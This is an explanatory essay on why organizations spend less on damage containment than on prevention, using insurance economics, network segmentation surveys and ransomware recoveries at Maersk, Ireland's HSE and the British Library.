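# Why organizations underinvest in damage containment relative to prevention

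## What containment is, and how to tell when too little is spent on it

Damage containment is the part of risk management that limits how much harm a failure does once it has happened, while prevention makes the failure less likely. A wall that keeps a fire out of the next room is containment, and so is a backup of a company's files that an intruder cannot reach. Critics often say that organizations spend readily on prevention but reluctantly on containment, and then suffer larger failures than they needed to. This complaint is common in computer security, wildfire, nuclear power, banking and, more recently, the use of AI systems that act on their own.

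An organization that spends ten times as much on prevention as on containment may be neglecting containment, or it may have divided its money correctly. Containment helps only when something fails, so it is worth less when good prevention makes failures rare. Working out whether an organization spends too little on containment takes a little algebra and some facts about what it knew when it decided, as well as its budget.

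### Prevention, detection, containment and response

A kitchen fire shows how containment differs from prevention, detection and response. A stove that switches itself off when a pan overheats is prevention, because it makes a fire less likely to start. A smoke alarm is detection, because it alerts the household sooner but doesn't change the fire. A fire door between the kitchen and the stairs is containment, because it holds the flames in one room. The fire brigade is response, which is the effort and money spent once the failure has begun.

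Containment differs from response in when the money is spent. A household has to buy and install a fire door before a fire starts, and has paid for it even if no fire ever comes. Recovery often works the same way. Restoring files from a backup feels like response, but someone had to make the copy and check that it would restore before anything went wrong, so tested means of recovery count as containment. A standing fire brigade is a borderline case, because the town pays for the station and the engines in advance and only the call-out is response in the strict sense.

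Detection needs its own category because it limits harm only if somebody can then act. An alarm in an empty house, with no fire door and no fire brigade in reach, does not reduce the damage. Economists who use two categories instead of four have put detection in both. Ceci and Cretarola (2025), in *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach*, place smoke detectors among the measures that make losses less frequent. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, a study of American health insurance, place the early detection of illness among the measures that make losses smaller. Either classification can be right, depending on what people do after detection.

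An insurance policy is not containment. It moves the bill to an insurer and leaves the kitchen burnt.

### Self-protection and self-insurance

The economic theory of this choice starts with Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. They pointed out that, besides buying insurance, people can lower the probability of a loss, which they called self-protection, or lower its size, which they called self-insurance even though no insurer is involved. Self-protection is prevention, and self-insurance is roughly containment. The match is inexact because economists also count cash reserves as self-insurance, and reserves help cover the financial loss without reducing the damage.

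The economics literature uses these terms differently. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the field by Courbage, Rey and Treich, uses "prevention" to cover containment as well. Its examples still show the difference. Stronger locks make a burglary less likely, while sprinklers and seat belts make a fire or a crash less harmful. Good brakes do both, because they prevent some accidents and slow the car in the rest.

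Now let x be the money that an organization spends on prevention and y the money it spends on containment. Write p(x) for the probability of a failure in a given year and L(y) for the harm the failure would do. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the harm. Ehrlich and Becker worked with a person's utility, but for an organization that simply counts money the task is to make this total as small as possible:

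p(x)L(y) + x + y

More spending pushes p and L down, and each further dollar pushes them down by less than the one before. The organization should therefore keep adding to each budget until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. A further dollar of prevention lowers the probability by -p'(x), where p' is the slope of p (a negative number, hence the minus sign). That reduction is worth the same fraction of the loss, L(y). Prevention is at its best level when

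-p'(x)L(y) = 1

A further dollar of containment shrinks the loss by -L'(y), but the organization collects that saving only if the failure happens, which it does with probability p(x). Containment is at its best level when

-p(x)L'(y) = 1

If the probability p(x) halves, each dollar of containment saves half as much on average, so the best containment budget shrinks. Ehrlich and Yin prove a version of this for a person who dislikes risk and has no market insurance. When self-protection becomes more effective, the best amount of self-protection rises and the best amount of self-insurance falls. A small containment budget is therefore not a mistake by itself, and a careful organization would choose one in a field where prevention works very well.

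Costs can have the same effect. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, considers a firm whose security staff must handle both prevention and recovery. If the two compete for the same people and budget, doing more of one makes the other more expensive. Doing more of one can also make the other less expensive, as when a single upgrade covers the setup costs of both.

Some theory even predicts that containment will crowd out prevention. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, imagine an island that floods every other year without dikes, every 6 years behind 6-foot dikes, and every 11 years behind 15-foot dikes. The island can also stockpile food for the flood year. Higher dikes reduce how much it must save each dry year, from a fifth of the stockpile when there are 5 dry years between floods to a tenth when there are 10. Suppose, though, that one branch of government runs the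 dikes and another the stockpile, and that the stockpile is big enough to make a wet year as comfortable as a dry one. The dike builders then see no benefit in rarer floods, overlook the reduction in yearly saving, and build nothing. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments tend to give too much attention to such insurance and too little to making disasters less likely.

*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives a different reason to expect the same tilt in computer networks. One badly protected machine can let an attacker into all the others, so how well a firm's prevention works depends partly on its neighbors, while its backups work regardless.

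I would not read too much into the island, though.

Most barriers, such as fire doors, cost the same however rare the loss they guard against, although a stockpile for floods gets cheaper to keep ready as floods get rarer. Ehrlich and Becker found that people have less reason to self-insure against rare losses than to buy an insurance policy. Grossklags and colleagues attribute this to the price of self-insurance, which does not fall as the loss becomes less likely.

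### A worked example

A firm faces a 10% chance each year of a failure that would cost it $50m, so its expected loss is $5m a year. Spending $1m a year on prevention would halve the chance of a failure, and spending $1m a year on containment would halve the loss from one.

| Yearly choice | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $50m | $5m | $0 | $5m |
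| Prevention only | 5% | $50m | $2.5m | $1m | $3.5m |
| Containment only | 10% | $25m | $2.5m | $1m | $3.5m |
| Both | 5% | $25m | $1.25m | $2m | $3.25m |

On its own, either measure saves $2.5m. Once the firm has bought prevention, containment saves only $1.25m. That is half what it would have saved before, and still more than the $1m it costs, so the firm should buy it. (For an owner who dislikes risk it is worth more than that.)

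Now suppose the firm wrongly believes that prevention has cut the chance of failure to 1% a year. It estimates the remaining expected loss at $0.5m a year, expects containment to save $0.25m of that, and decides not to buy it. The decision would be right if the belief were true. The mistake costs the firm an average of $0.25m a year, but this is hard to notice until a failure costs $50m instead of $25m. The firm won't quickly learn the true risk from experience either, because ten years without a failure is about 90% likely if the risk is 1% a year and still about 60% likely if it is 5%.

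Containment breaks even at a 4% risk, where it saves the $1m it costs. If prevention had really brought the risk down to 3%, the firm would have been right to refuse containment. The example also doesn't show that the firm should split its budget evenly. If a second million spent on prevention would halve the risk again, to 2.5%, it would save the same $1.25m as containment, and the two would be equally good. Containment is the better purchase once the firm has used up the cheap preventive fixes.

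A firm can have all the figures right and still refuse to pay for containment if its measure of risk leaves out the size of rare losses. Value-at-Risk, which is common in finance, is the smallest amount that losses have at most a chosen chance, say 5%, of exceeding. Before prevention, the firm's Value-at-Risk is $50m. Once prevention cuts the chance of a loss to 5%, it is zero, and it would still be zero if the loss were $500m. Chong shows that a decision-maker who minimizes this measure together with the cost of reducing risk never needs to buy both prevention and containment. Tail Value-at-Risk, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, stays at $50m after prevention but falls to $25m with containment, and under that measure a mixture can be best.

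The best-known formula for security budgets leaves out containment. In the Gordon-Loeb model, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains for managers, a firm estimates the probability of a breach and the loss it would cause, then works out how much each additional $1m of spending would save. Spending lowers the probability of a breach but not the loss. For two broad classes of breach function, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The manufacturer in the article's made-up example has divided up its databases to limit the damage from a breach, but it did this before the calculation starts, and the cost isn't included. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that come in bursts, but spending still works by lowering the probability of a breach. A manager who follows such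 a model may set the prevention budget well and never consider containment.

### Three tests for neglect

We should judge whether containment was worth its cost by what the organization could have known when it decided, because any fire door looks cheap after a $50m fire. Organizations often had poor figures to work from. Pfleeger, Golinelli and colleagues (2008) reported in *Cybersecurity Economic Issues* that firms had no accurate figures for the rate and severity of attacks, the cost of the damage or the price of all their defenses, and could not say how much security an extra dollar bought. Where this is still true, a case can show that containment was probably worth buying, but seldom how far its value exceeded its cost.

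Whether a firm spends too little on containment also depends on whose losses count. *Investing in Cybersecurity* distinguishes a firm's private loss from the loss that its breach causes to others. Suppose that a failure at the firm whose true risk is 3% would also cost its customers $50m, and that containment would halve this loss too. Containment would save the firm an expected $0.75m, so it sensibly declines to pay $1m. The expected saving rises to $1.5m when customers' losses are included, so society gets too little containment.

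A refusal on the record, such as a rejected budget request or a regulator's recommendation that a company argued down, is evidence that the organization chose not to spend on a containment measure, and it usually shows why. A different explanation is needed if the organization never considered the measure, or if it believed it already had containment because it had backups, which nobody had tried to restore. Some reasons for declining a measure are sound. *Should We Do More When We Know Less?* (Li and Peter, 2018) shows that doubt about how well a measure will work lowers what a cautious buyer would pay for self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but not what they would pay for self-protection, which reduces its probability, provided the average effect is the same.

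An organization that underfunded both prevention and containment may have been short of money, or it may have misjudged the size of the loss. Pfleeger and colleagues cite a survey whose respondents had historically underestimated the costs of breaches by a factor of seven to ten. A firm that mistook a $50m loss for a $7m one would expect the first $1m of prevention to save about $0.35m, so it would reject that spending as well as containment. A firm with too much faith in prevention would pay for prevention in full and reject only containment.

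## Dividing computer networks so that intruders cannot spread

Network segmentation means dividing an organization's network into zones and letting only certain traffic pass between them, so that someone who breaks into one machine cannot easily reach the rest. It does little to prevent the first break-in, so it counts as containment. Most large organizations have started segmenting their networks, but few have finished.

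### How an intruder moves

An attack often begins with a stolen password or an infected laptop. The laptop seldom holds what the attacker wants, so the attacker uses it to find other machines and the passwords stored on them, then repeats the search from each new machine. Security engineers call this lateral movement. It is easiest on a "flat" network, where any machine can try to connect to any other. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives the example of a company that keeps all its servers in one zone, where any compromised laptop may be able to reach them.

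In PwC's *Pentest story*, hired testers started on a client's flat network without a login and found the readable password of an administrator's account. A program that installed software updates on machines across the network used that account, so the password gave the testers administrative control of the whole Windows network.

### NotPetya at Maersk

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping group Maersk. Suspicion soon fell on an update to MeDoc, a Ukrainian accounting program. In a podcast recorded that week, which accompanies his *The inside story of the Maersk NotPetya ransomware attack*, the security writer Graham Cluley explained that the malware searched each computer's memory for administrators' passwords and exploited a flaw in Windows. It spread less aggressively between companies than inside them. A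 multinational with an office in Ukraine and a flat, undivided network could therefore carry the malware to every other country where the company operated.

Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, said that NotPetya infected 55,000 client machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, "when it basically ran out of things to infect". By his figures in Computer Weekly, the attack destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 1,000 of 1,200 applications and 3,500 of 6,200 servers, although that server total conflicts with the 7,000 he said were infected. Banks ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). The infection spread too quickly for detection and response to stop it, so only barriers already in place could have limited the damage.

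NotPetya attacked Windows, so Maersk's mainframes, Linux machines and backup storage survived, although the index to the backups was on an infected server. The worst loss was Active Directory, the Windows service that records every user's account and permissions. The only remaining copy was on a server in Lagos (other accounts say Ghana) that a power cut had taken offline. Maersk sent the company jet for the hard drive, and Banks told a conference audience in 2025 that this saved up to four weeks. The copy survived by luck, but one kept offline deliberately would have served the same purpose and cost very little.

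Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, as ITPro reported in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. According to Supply Chain Dive, he added that the job would normally take six months and that shipping volume fell by only 20% in the meantime. Banks gave a slower timetable in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* (2019), saying that it took two weeks to restore global applications and four to restore all laptops. He later said that the business took three months to come fully back online.

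The cost is also uncertain. Maersk put the financial impact at $250m to $300m in its results for the third quarter of 2017, which CILT(UK) reprinted in *A.P. Møller*. Banks said in 2025 that the attack and recovery had cost $700m, not counting lost revenue. Maersk's figure is better documented because it comes from published accounts.

Maersk illustrates well how much damage an attack can do on a flat network, but it is weaker evidence that companies neglect containment in particular. Banks said in 2019 that Maersk had been "not unusually weak", and that it could not keep its data in one well-defended place because its business depends on sharing it. Gavin Ashton, who worked in security at Maersk during the attack, thinks many organizations fail at basic prevention. In a passage that Cluley quotes, he accepts that some attack will eventually get through, but he complains of "defeatist wisdom"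 and tells companies to try to keep attackers out first. If he is right about Maersk, it had underinvested in prevention as well.

Dividing a network into zones would not necessarily have stopped NotPetya. Administrators need to reach machines in every zone, and malware that steals an administrator's password can use the same routes unless the rules between zones restrict those too.

### How engineers divide a network

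Macro-segmentation separates large areas of a network, such as offices, data centers and factory floors. Micro-segmentation puts a boundary around a single application or machine. CISA describes much the same sequence of steps for both.

Suppose a hospital wants to isolate its payroll system. Its engineers first list the machines involved, a web server and a database. They record the traffic for several weeks to learn which connections payroll needs, and find that staff laptops connect to the web server and the web server queries the database. They then write rules that allow those two kinds of connection and block everything else.

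Next the engineers test the rules in what CISA calls permissive mode, in which forbidden traffic still passes but sets off an alert. Each alert is either suspicious activity or a legitimate connection that the engineers missed. Once the alerts stop, they start blocking forbidden traffic, at first for a small group of users and with a way to undo the change. Then somebody has to keep the rules current as machines and applications change.

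Rules based on observed traffic can block legitimate traffic that the engineers never saw. If a hospital's payroll system sends a file to the tax office once a year, in January, and the engineers watched traffic in March and tested the rules in April, the rules will block that file the following January, and the hospital's own security team will have caused an outage. Smaller zones leave an intruder less room, but they need more rules, and each one could block legitimate traffic. Some equipment, such as older industrial controllers, can't run the software that enforces rules on the machine itself, so the surrounding network has to enforce them.

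Dividing a network takes time. Mike Elmore, the security chief of the drug company GSK, says in Elisity's *90% of Organizations Are Falling Behind on Microsegmentation* (2026) that older methods took six months for a single site, with 75 sites to do. Elisity sells a newer method, so it had a commercial interest in publishing his remark.

### Whether segmentation reduces losses

Most figures on segmentation come from companies that sell it. Cisco's *The Segmentation Report* (2025), based on a survey of 1,000 people who know their organization's network security, found that organizations with complete macro- and micro-segmentation took an average of 20 days to contain and recover from their latest breach, compared with 29 days for the others. Akamai's *Segmentation Impact Study* (2025), a survey of 1,200 security and technology leaders, found that users of micro-segmentation contained ransomware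 21% faster, and that those with revenue above $1bn contained it 33% faster.

These are correlations, and the quality of the security team could explain them. An organization able to finish a project this difficult probably has a good team, which would recover faster anyway. Akamai's own data support this explanation, since 46% of organizations with a dedicated security operations center apply micro-segmentation to their applications, compared with 31% of those without one. Neither survey measured financial losses.

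Most evidence from outside the vendors' surveys is about how segmentation contains attacks. *Why network segmentation projects fail* (Dube, 2026) cites experiments in which simulated attacks stayed inside the zone where they began, but notes a shortage of studies of real deployments. It also quotes a 2025 report on cybersecurity from the US National Academies, which found that most established practices rest on common sense rather than rigorous evidence. A working barrier almost certainly slows an intruder, but how much money it saves an average firm is much less clear. Without that number, a firm cannot do the calculation in the previous section with any precision.

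### How many organizations have done it

In Cisco's survey, 79% of respondents called segmentation a top priority, but only 33% said their organization had fully implemented both kinds. Akamai found that about 90% had some form of segmentation and 35% had micro-segmentation. The research firm Omdia surveyed American healthcare and manufacturing organizations for Elisity and found that only 9% of those with a micro-segmentation program had covered more than 80% of their critical systems. Vendors paid for all three surveys, and a large gap between what customers want and what they have helps vendors sell, so the surveys' definitions deserve a close look.

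| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 1,000 people worldwide | Both kinds complete and consistent in all relevant environments | 33% |
| Cisco | The same | Micro-segmentation mostly or fully complete | 73% |
| Akamai | About 1,200 leaders worldwide | Micro-segmentation in use | 35% |
| Elisity | 352 US security leaders | Micro-segmentation of critical systems implemented | 24% |
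| Elisity | 334 of them, with programs under way | Over four fifths of critical systems covered, now or in plans | 9% |

Depending on the question, either three quarters of large organizations have done most of their micro-segmentation or only a quarter have done any. Cisco's 33% is a very strict measure, since it leaves out a company that has finished one kind of segmentation and nearly finished the other. Omdia's 9% comes from a question about what share of systems "have been or are planned to be" segmented, so even the plans of most respondents fall well short of full coverage. That might be neglect, but it might also be a sensible decision to protect the most important systems and leave the rest.

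Of the 352 respondents to Omdia's survey, 76% had introduced multi-factor authentication, a mainly preventive measure that asks for a second proof of identity at login, and 70% had software that detects attacks on individual machines. Only 24% had micro-segmented their critical systems. Among these surveys, this result most directly supports the claim that containment lags behind prevention, but it counts organizations rather than dollars, and a second login step is far easier to add than several hundred traffic rules.

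### Why segmentation projects fail

Rohit Dube, who works at Cisco, studied failed segmentation projects through a survey that Cisco funded. In early 2026, a research firm questioned 400 American network security practitioners for him. Each described one failed project from the previous two years at an organization with at least 500 employees. Some projects were cancelled or rolled back, while others finished late, over budget or short of their aims. The firm started with 4,921 people, excluded 3,050 as ineligible and dropped another 1,271 for poor-quality responses, such as those from people who rushed through the questions.

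Respondents rated twelve possible causes from 1 (strongly disagree that it applied) to 5 (strongly agree). Six could sink any computing project:

- unclear goals
- weak sponsorship from senior leaders
- changing scope
- a timeline unrealistic for the resources available
- poor handling of risks
- poor coordination

The other six are particular to segmentation:

- a complex environment
- not knowing what machines exist
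- difficulty telling legitimate traffic from the rest
- too much manual work on rules
- immature tools
- fear of outages

Fear of outages had the highest average, at 4.2, but its lead is too small to mean much. Seven of the other causes scored 4.1, and all twelve averages lie between 3.8 and 4.2. People who had been through a failed project tended to agree that nearly all of the causes had played a part.

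Dube therefore looked for groups of projects with different patterns of answers, using latent class analysis. The method assumes that the respondents are a mixture of hidden groups. Let w(k) be the share of respondents in group k, and let qj(xj|k) be the chance that a member of that group gives answer xj to question j. The probability of a full set of twelve answers is then a sum over the groups:

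P(x1, ..., x12) = Σ w(k) · q1(x1|k) · ... · q12(x12|k)

A computer searches for the shares and chances that make the 400 actual sets of answers most likely, then assigns each respondent to the best-fitting group. Dube settled on four groups.

| Group | Share | Pattern of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect Storm | 50.2% | At least 93% agreed with every one of the twelve causes |
| Diffuse Friction | 33.5% | Between 57% and 76% agreed with each cause |
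| Operational Drag | 8.5% | Most rejected the management causes; 56% blamed manual work on rules, and 56% fear of outages |
| Scope & Visibility Trap | 7.8% | All blamed changing scope; 94% did not know their machines well enough, and 84% feared outages |

The number of groups is partly a matter of judgment. Two groups scored best on one standard criterion, which penalizes complicated models heavily. When Dube repeated the analysis on 200 resampled versions of the data, the groupings matched the original only moderately, with an average score of 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

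The largest group could also contain people who agree with survey statements out of habit. Dube checked and found that only 12 of its 201 members had given the same answer to all twelve questions. Half of the group's projects had included a campus network, which connects offices and their many different devices, compared with 29% in Diffuse Friction and 21% in Operational Drag. A habit of agreeing would not produce that difference, but Dube concedes that the check cannot rule the habit out.

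A more serious limitation is that Dube studied no successful projects. Teams that succeeded may have feared outages just as much. The survey also left out every organization that never began a project, where neglect is likely to be clearest.

### Neglected, or wanted but hard

Few organizations have finished segmenting their networks. This may be because they undervalue containment, or because they want segmentation but find it too difficult.

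There is a good deal of evidence that dividing a network is difficult. Cisco's respondents in 2025 named a complex environment as an obstacle most often, at 54%, while 30% named limited budget or resources. An analyst at Forrester (2026), a research firm, has heard several versions of a joke that starting a micro-segmentation project is a great way to get fired.

Fear of outages can also be a sound reason not to divide a network. In the earlier worked example, containment cost $1m a year and saved an expected $1.25m once the firm had bought prevention. If the new rules also carried a 10% yearly chance of an outage costing $5m, the expected cost of containment would rise to $1.5m, more than it saved, and the firm would be right to decline it.

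But Dube's figures also contain signs of underinvestment. Across his four groups combined, about 82% of respondents agreed that the timeline had been unrealistic for the resources available, about 72% that senior leaders had given too little support, and about 85% that fear of outages had limited the project. Asked for the single most important change they would make, around 70% proposed better project management, including clearer goals, more money and firmer backing, while only 30% proposed something specific to segmentation. The split was nearly the same in all four groups, even where respondents had mostly blamed technical problems.

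It is also easy to say that segmentation is a top priority, especially for the security staff who answer these surveys. Akamai found that security teams want it, infrastructure teams support it and compliance teams require it, but no one feels fully accountable for delivering it. An engineer whose rule stops payroll will get complaints the same day, but nobody gets comparable credit when a boundary stops an intruder. Decision-makers may therefore fear outages more than the organization should.

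On balance, difficulty explains more of the gap than indifference. Most large organizations already have the coarse version, macro-segmentation, which is cheaper and easier. In Cisco's survey, 76% of respondents said that theirs was mostly or fully complete. Organizations stall on the fine-grained version, which costs more and carries a higher risk of outages. Indifference is a better explanation when an organization does not take an inexpensive step that would reduce the difficulty. Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026) recommends safe testing of rules and a phased introduction where teams fear outages, as well as stronger backing from executives.

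The value of containment may also be rising. According to Forrester, new AI models have made it clearer that organizations cannot patch software flaws quickly enough, and this has revived interest in micro-segmentation. Under the algebra, containment is worth more when prevention works less well.

### Payment-card rules and a saving every year

Most containment helps an organization only in a disaster, but network segmentation can also reduce the routine work of complying with PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. The standard applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data, and it covers the machines that handle the data as well as those connected to them. On a flat network, which has no internal boundaries, that can mean every machine. The standard does not require segmentation, but a retailer with 2,000 machines, of which 50 handle cards, can put those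 50 in a separate zone, show that the boundary works, and remove most of the others from the assessment. It then has fewer machines to secure to the standard and show the assessor each year.

In the worked example, containment broke even at a 4% yearly risk. If it also cut yearly compliance costs by $0.4m, it would break even at 2.4%. The manager who pays for it could cite that saving in the next budget, whether or not an attack occurs.

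Surveys suggest that this kind of return matters to buyers. When Omdia asked what benefits respondents expected from micro-segmentation, 45% named compliance with regulations such as PCI DSS, 29% better protection against ransomware and lateral movement, and 15% savings from fewer breaches and less downtime. In Akamai's survey, 85% said that segmentation simplified audits, though only 33% had seen lower audit costs, and 60% said that insurers had cut their premiums because of better segmentation. Akamai's figures are self-reported and come from a vendor's study, and those on audits cover audits in general, not just PCI DSS.

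A retailer that isolates its 50 card-handling machines has addressed the risk the standard covers, the theft of card data. Dividing the other 1,950 machines would not reduce its assessment costs any further, but if they are left undivided, malware like NotPetya could still spread through all of them.

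## Recovering from ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organization's files. The attackers then offer to sell the key needed to read them. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. If no internal boundary stops the software from spreading, as at Maersk, the organization has to rebuild from whatever copies survive. Nearly nine in ten British businesses keep backups, but far fewer have planned and rehearsed what they would do after losing all their computers at once.

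### Why a backup may not be enough

Suppose a wholesaler copies its files every night to a second server. Intruders who steal an administrator's password can often log in to that server too and delete the copies before encrypting the originals. The wholesaler needs at least one copy that its ordinary network cannot reach, such as a tape in a cupboard. It also needs a separate login for the backup system, so that one stolen password does not give access to both systems.

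The wholesaler then needs clean machines to restore the copy to. It also has to check the copy for the intruders' software, which they may have planted weeks before the attack. It has to restore the service that checks passwords first, because staff cannot use the stock system without it. And if it restores the stock database to Tuesday and the orders database to Friday, their records of what it has sold will not match.

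If an organization has to restore 4,500 servers after a ransomware attack and can restore 50 a day, it will wait 90 days for the last one, so it should decide beforehand which 50 to restore first. Without a rehearsal, it won't know whether its engineers can restore 50 a day or only 10.

PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review of an attack on Ireland's health service, recommends that every organization have offline backups, a ranked list of systems and a tested procedure for restoring them all to the same point in time. It also recommends planning how to work without computers for up to several weeks. These measures limit the harm from encryption, but they cannot make stolen files secret again.

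### What British businesses have in place

The UK government's science and technology department, DSIT, surveys businesses every year about their cyber defenses. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

| Measure | Main purpose | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of some kind | Containment | 88% | 90% |
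| Up-to-date malware protection | Prevention | 81% | 93% |
| Firewalls | Prevention | 74% | 93% |
| Two-factor authentication | Prevention | 47% | 90% |
| Separate Wi-Fi for staff and visitors | Containment | 38% | 85% |
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | Prevention | 34% | 73% |
| Continuity plan that covers cyberattacks | Containment | 33% | 85% |
| Formal incident response plan | Containment | 25% | 76% |

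These figures do not show a general preference for prevention. More businesses have backups than have malware protection or firewalls, and only a third have a policy of installing updates promptly, which is also a preventive measure. Businesses seem to buy what they can set up once and leave running, whether it prevents attacks or contains them, and to put off what needs ongoing attention.

The low figures for plans mostly reflect very small firms, which make up most of the business population. Only 21% of businesses with fewer than ten employees have a formal response plan, and many of the rest may be right not to write one. About 1% of businesses reported a ransomware attack in the previous year. If an attack would cost a small shop £20,000, the shop's expected loss is £200 a year, and a plan that halved the damage would save £100, less than the value of the day the owner might spend writing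 it. Among businesses that had noticed any breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and only one in twenty reported a cost of £4,000 or more. But DSIT warns that a survey of this size measures rare, very expensive attacks poorly.

Large firms have much more to lose, and three quarters of them have a plan. But in 44 longer interviews with organizations of various sizes, the researchers found that response plans were "largely untested or incomplete". Someone at a large manufacturer admitted that nobody had tested its plan, and said, "This keeps me awake at night." The interviews are not a representative sample, so we can't tell from them how many large firms are in this position.

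Testing a plan can be cheap. At one large entertainment company, an employee acted as games master while colleagues talked through an imaginary ransomware attack, which raised some useful questions. The exercise would not have shown whether a backup tape could be read, but cost is still a poor explanation for why a company that worries about its untested plan does not spend an afternoon talking it through.

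### What happens to the victims

For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos commissioned a survey of 2,158 organizations, each with between 100 and 5,000 employees, that ransomware had hit in the previous year. The attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases. Of the organizations whose data they encrypted, 66% restored from backups and 48% paid the ransom, so at least 14% did both. The share that restored from backups was up from 54% a year earlier, but still below the 73% recorded in 2022.

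The survey also gives a reason to value containment. Among organizations whose attackers got in with stolen passwords or other credentials, 97% had some form of multi-factor authentication and still had to recover from an attack. Some had probably not applied it everywhere, and a survey of victims cannot show how many attacks it stopped at other organizations.

Recovery cost $1.7m on average, not counting any ransom, while the median was $375,000. A few very expensive attacks raised the average. The expected loss depends on the average, but a manager who asks colleagues at other firms what their attacks cost will mostly hear figures closer to the median. If the manager estimates the expected loss from $375,000, they will value containment at less than a quarter of its worth.

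Most victims recovered fairly quickly, 55% of them within a week and 83% within a month. Only 3% took more than three months.

Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) is less encouraging. Veeam, which sells backup software, surveyed more than 900 security leaders and found that 90% were confident of recovering from an attack within their own target times. But where ransomware had encrypted data or disrupted operations, only 28% of victims had recovered all the affected data, and 44% had recovered less than three quarters of it.

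As Veeam acknowledges, the 90% and 28% figures measure different things. The first is about speed and covers all respondents, while the second is about completeness and covers only victims. The difference between them therefore doesn't show how overconfident managers are. A company could restore every important system on time and still lose an old archive. Compare the Cloud's *Veeam Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026), a news report on the survey, gives the average share of data recovered as 72%.

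One of Veeam's interviews is better evidence of false confidence. An executive at a large American company recalled a rehearsal at which the board asked, "Wait, we don't have the ability to recover?" The company couldn't recover at the time because its backup system was too old. It has since bought storage that intruders cannot alter. In the survey, 40% of victims whose security budgets had grown recovered everything, compared with 16% of the others. Veeam, which has an obvious interest in larger budgets, notes that this is only a correlation.

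### Ireland's health service, 2021

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs public health care for about five million people. On 18 March 2021 an employee opened an infected spreadsheet attached to an email. The intruders spent eight weeks moving around what PwC describes as a flat network, and early on 14 May they set off ransomware called Conti. Management estimated that it encrypted about 80% of the HSE's computing environment. To stop the spread, the HSE switched off all its systems, including those the ransomware had not affected. According to the technology site The Stack, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals canceled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

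The HSE's engineers first tried to use its backups. They found that they would have to restore most systems from disks or tapes, which would have taken much longer than decrypting them, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General. The HSE had copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time, so PwC thinks it would probably have lost a significant amount of data.

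The HSE refused to pay the ransom of almost $20m, but on 20 May the attackers posted a working decryption key anyway. Even with the key, the HSE needed until 21 September, 130 days after the attack, to decrypt all its servers and restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

The HSE had no ranked list of clinical systems, so its teams could not restore the most urgent ones first. It did have a written recovery plan for Active Directory, the accounts service that Maersk nearly lost, and restored it within days. The plan may have helped, but engineers would have started with Active Directory anyway because so many other systems depend on it.

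Managers knew about some of these weaknesses. In 2019 the HSE's internal auditors reported that its data centers had no standard approach to backup and recovery and that the national policy was unfinished. Management accepted their recommendations. By the time of the attack, the HSE had rated a cyber incident in its risk register as 75% likely, with a major impact.

The HSE's prevention was weak too, so misplaced faith in prevention does not explain its poor preparation. The first infected computer had gone more than a year without an antivirus update, and about 15 people worked on security for an organization with more than 70,000 devices. PwC found that nobody had fully explained the danger to the board, and that the HSE's emergency plans covered storms, pandemics and terrorism but assumed that its computers would keep working. The HSE seems to have underfunded computing generally and underestimated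 how much damage an attack could do.

Two other organizations connected to the same network escaped widespread encryption. Monitoring services at Beaumont Hospital and the Department of Health alerted staff, who blocked the attackers before the ransomware ran. The department had sought a three-year monitoring contract costing €61,000. The HSE also received warnings, from Beaumont on 12 May and from its antivirus supplier on 13 May, but did not open an investigation.

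The attack cost the HSE €51m in 2021, excluding its staff's time and the costs of independently run hospitals. Carrying out PwC's recommendations would cost an estimated €657m over seven years. That estimate covers prevention and detection as well as containment, and includes a lot of overdue modernization, whereas ranking the clinical systems would have required only a series of meetings.

### The British Library, 2023

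The British Library had safe copies of its collections but could not restore them quickly. On 28 October 2023, it discovered that the Rhysida gang had copied about 600GB of its files and encrypted or destroyed many of its servers. The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) says that the destruction of servers did the most damage, because it left the library with nowhere to put its data. Many of its old programs also had no support from their makers or could not run on secure new equipment, so the library had to replace or upgrade them.

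A searchable catalogue returned after eleven weeks. The library expected to finish rebuilding its basic infrastructure in mid-April 2024 and only then begin restoring systems and data in phases. Muncaster (2024) reports in *AI Autopsy* that the library had spent £1.6m on recovery by March 2024. *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026), from Databarracks, a company that sells recovery services, describes the recovery as a multi-year program that cost more than ten times the ransom demand, which the library did not pay.

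Some of the library kept working because it did not depend on the damaged servers. Finance and payroll ran in the cloud and carried on normally, and newer security software protected the laptops and desktop computers. The buildings and exhibitions stayed open.

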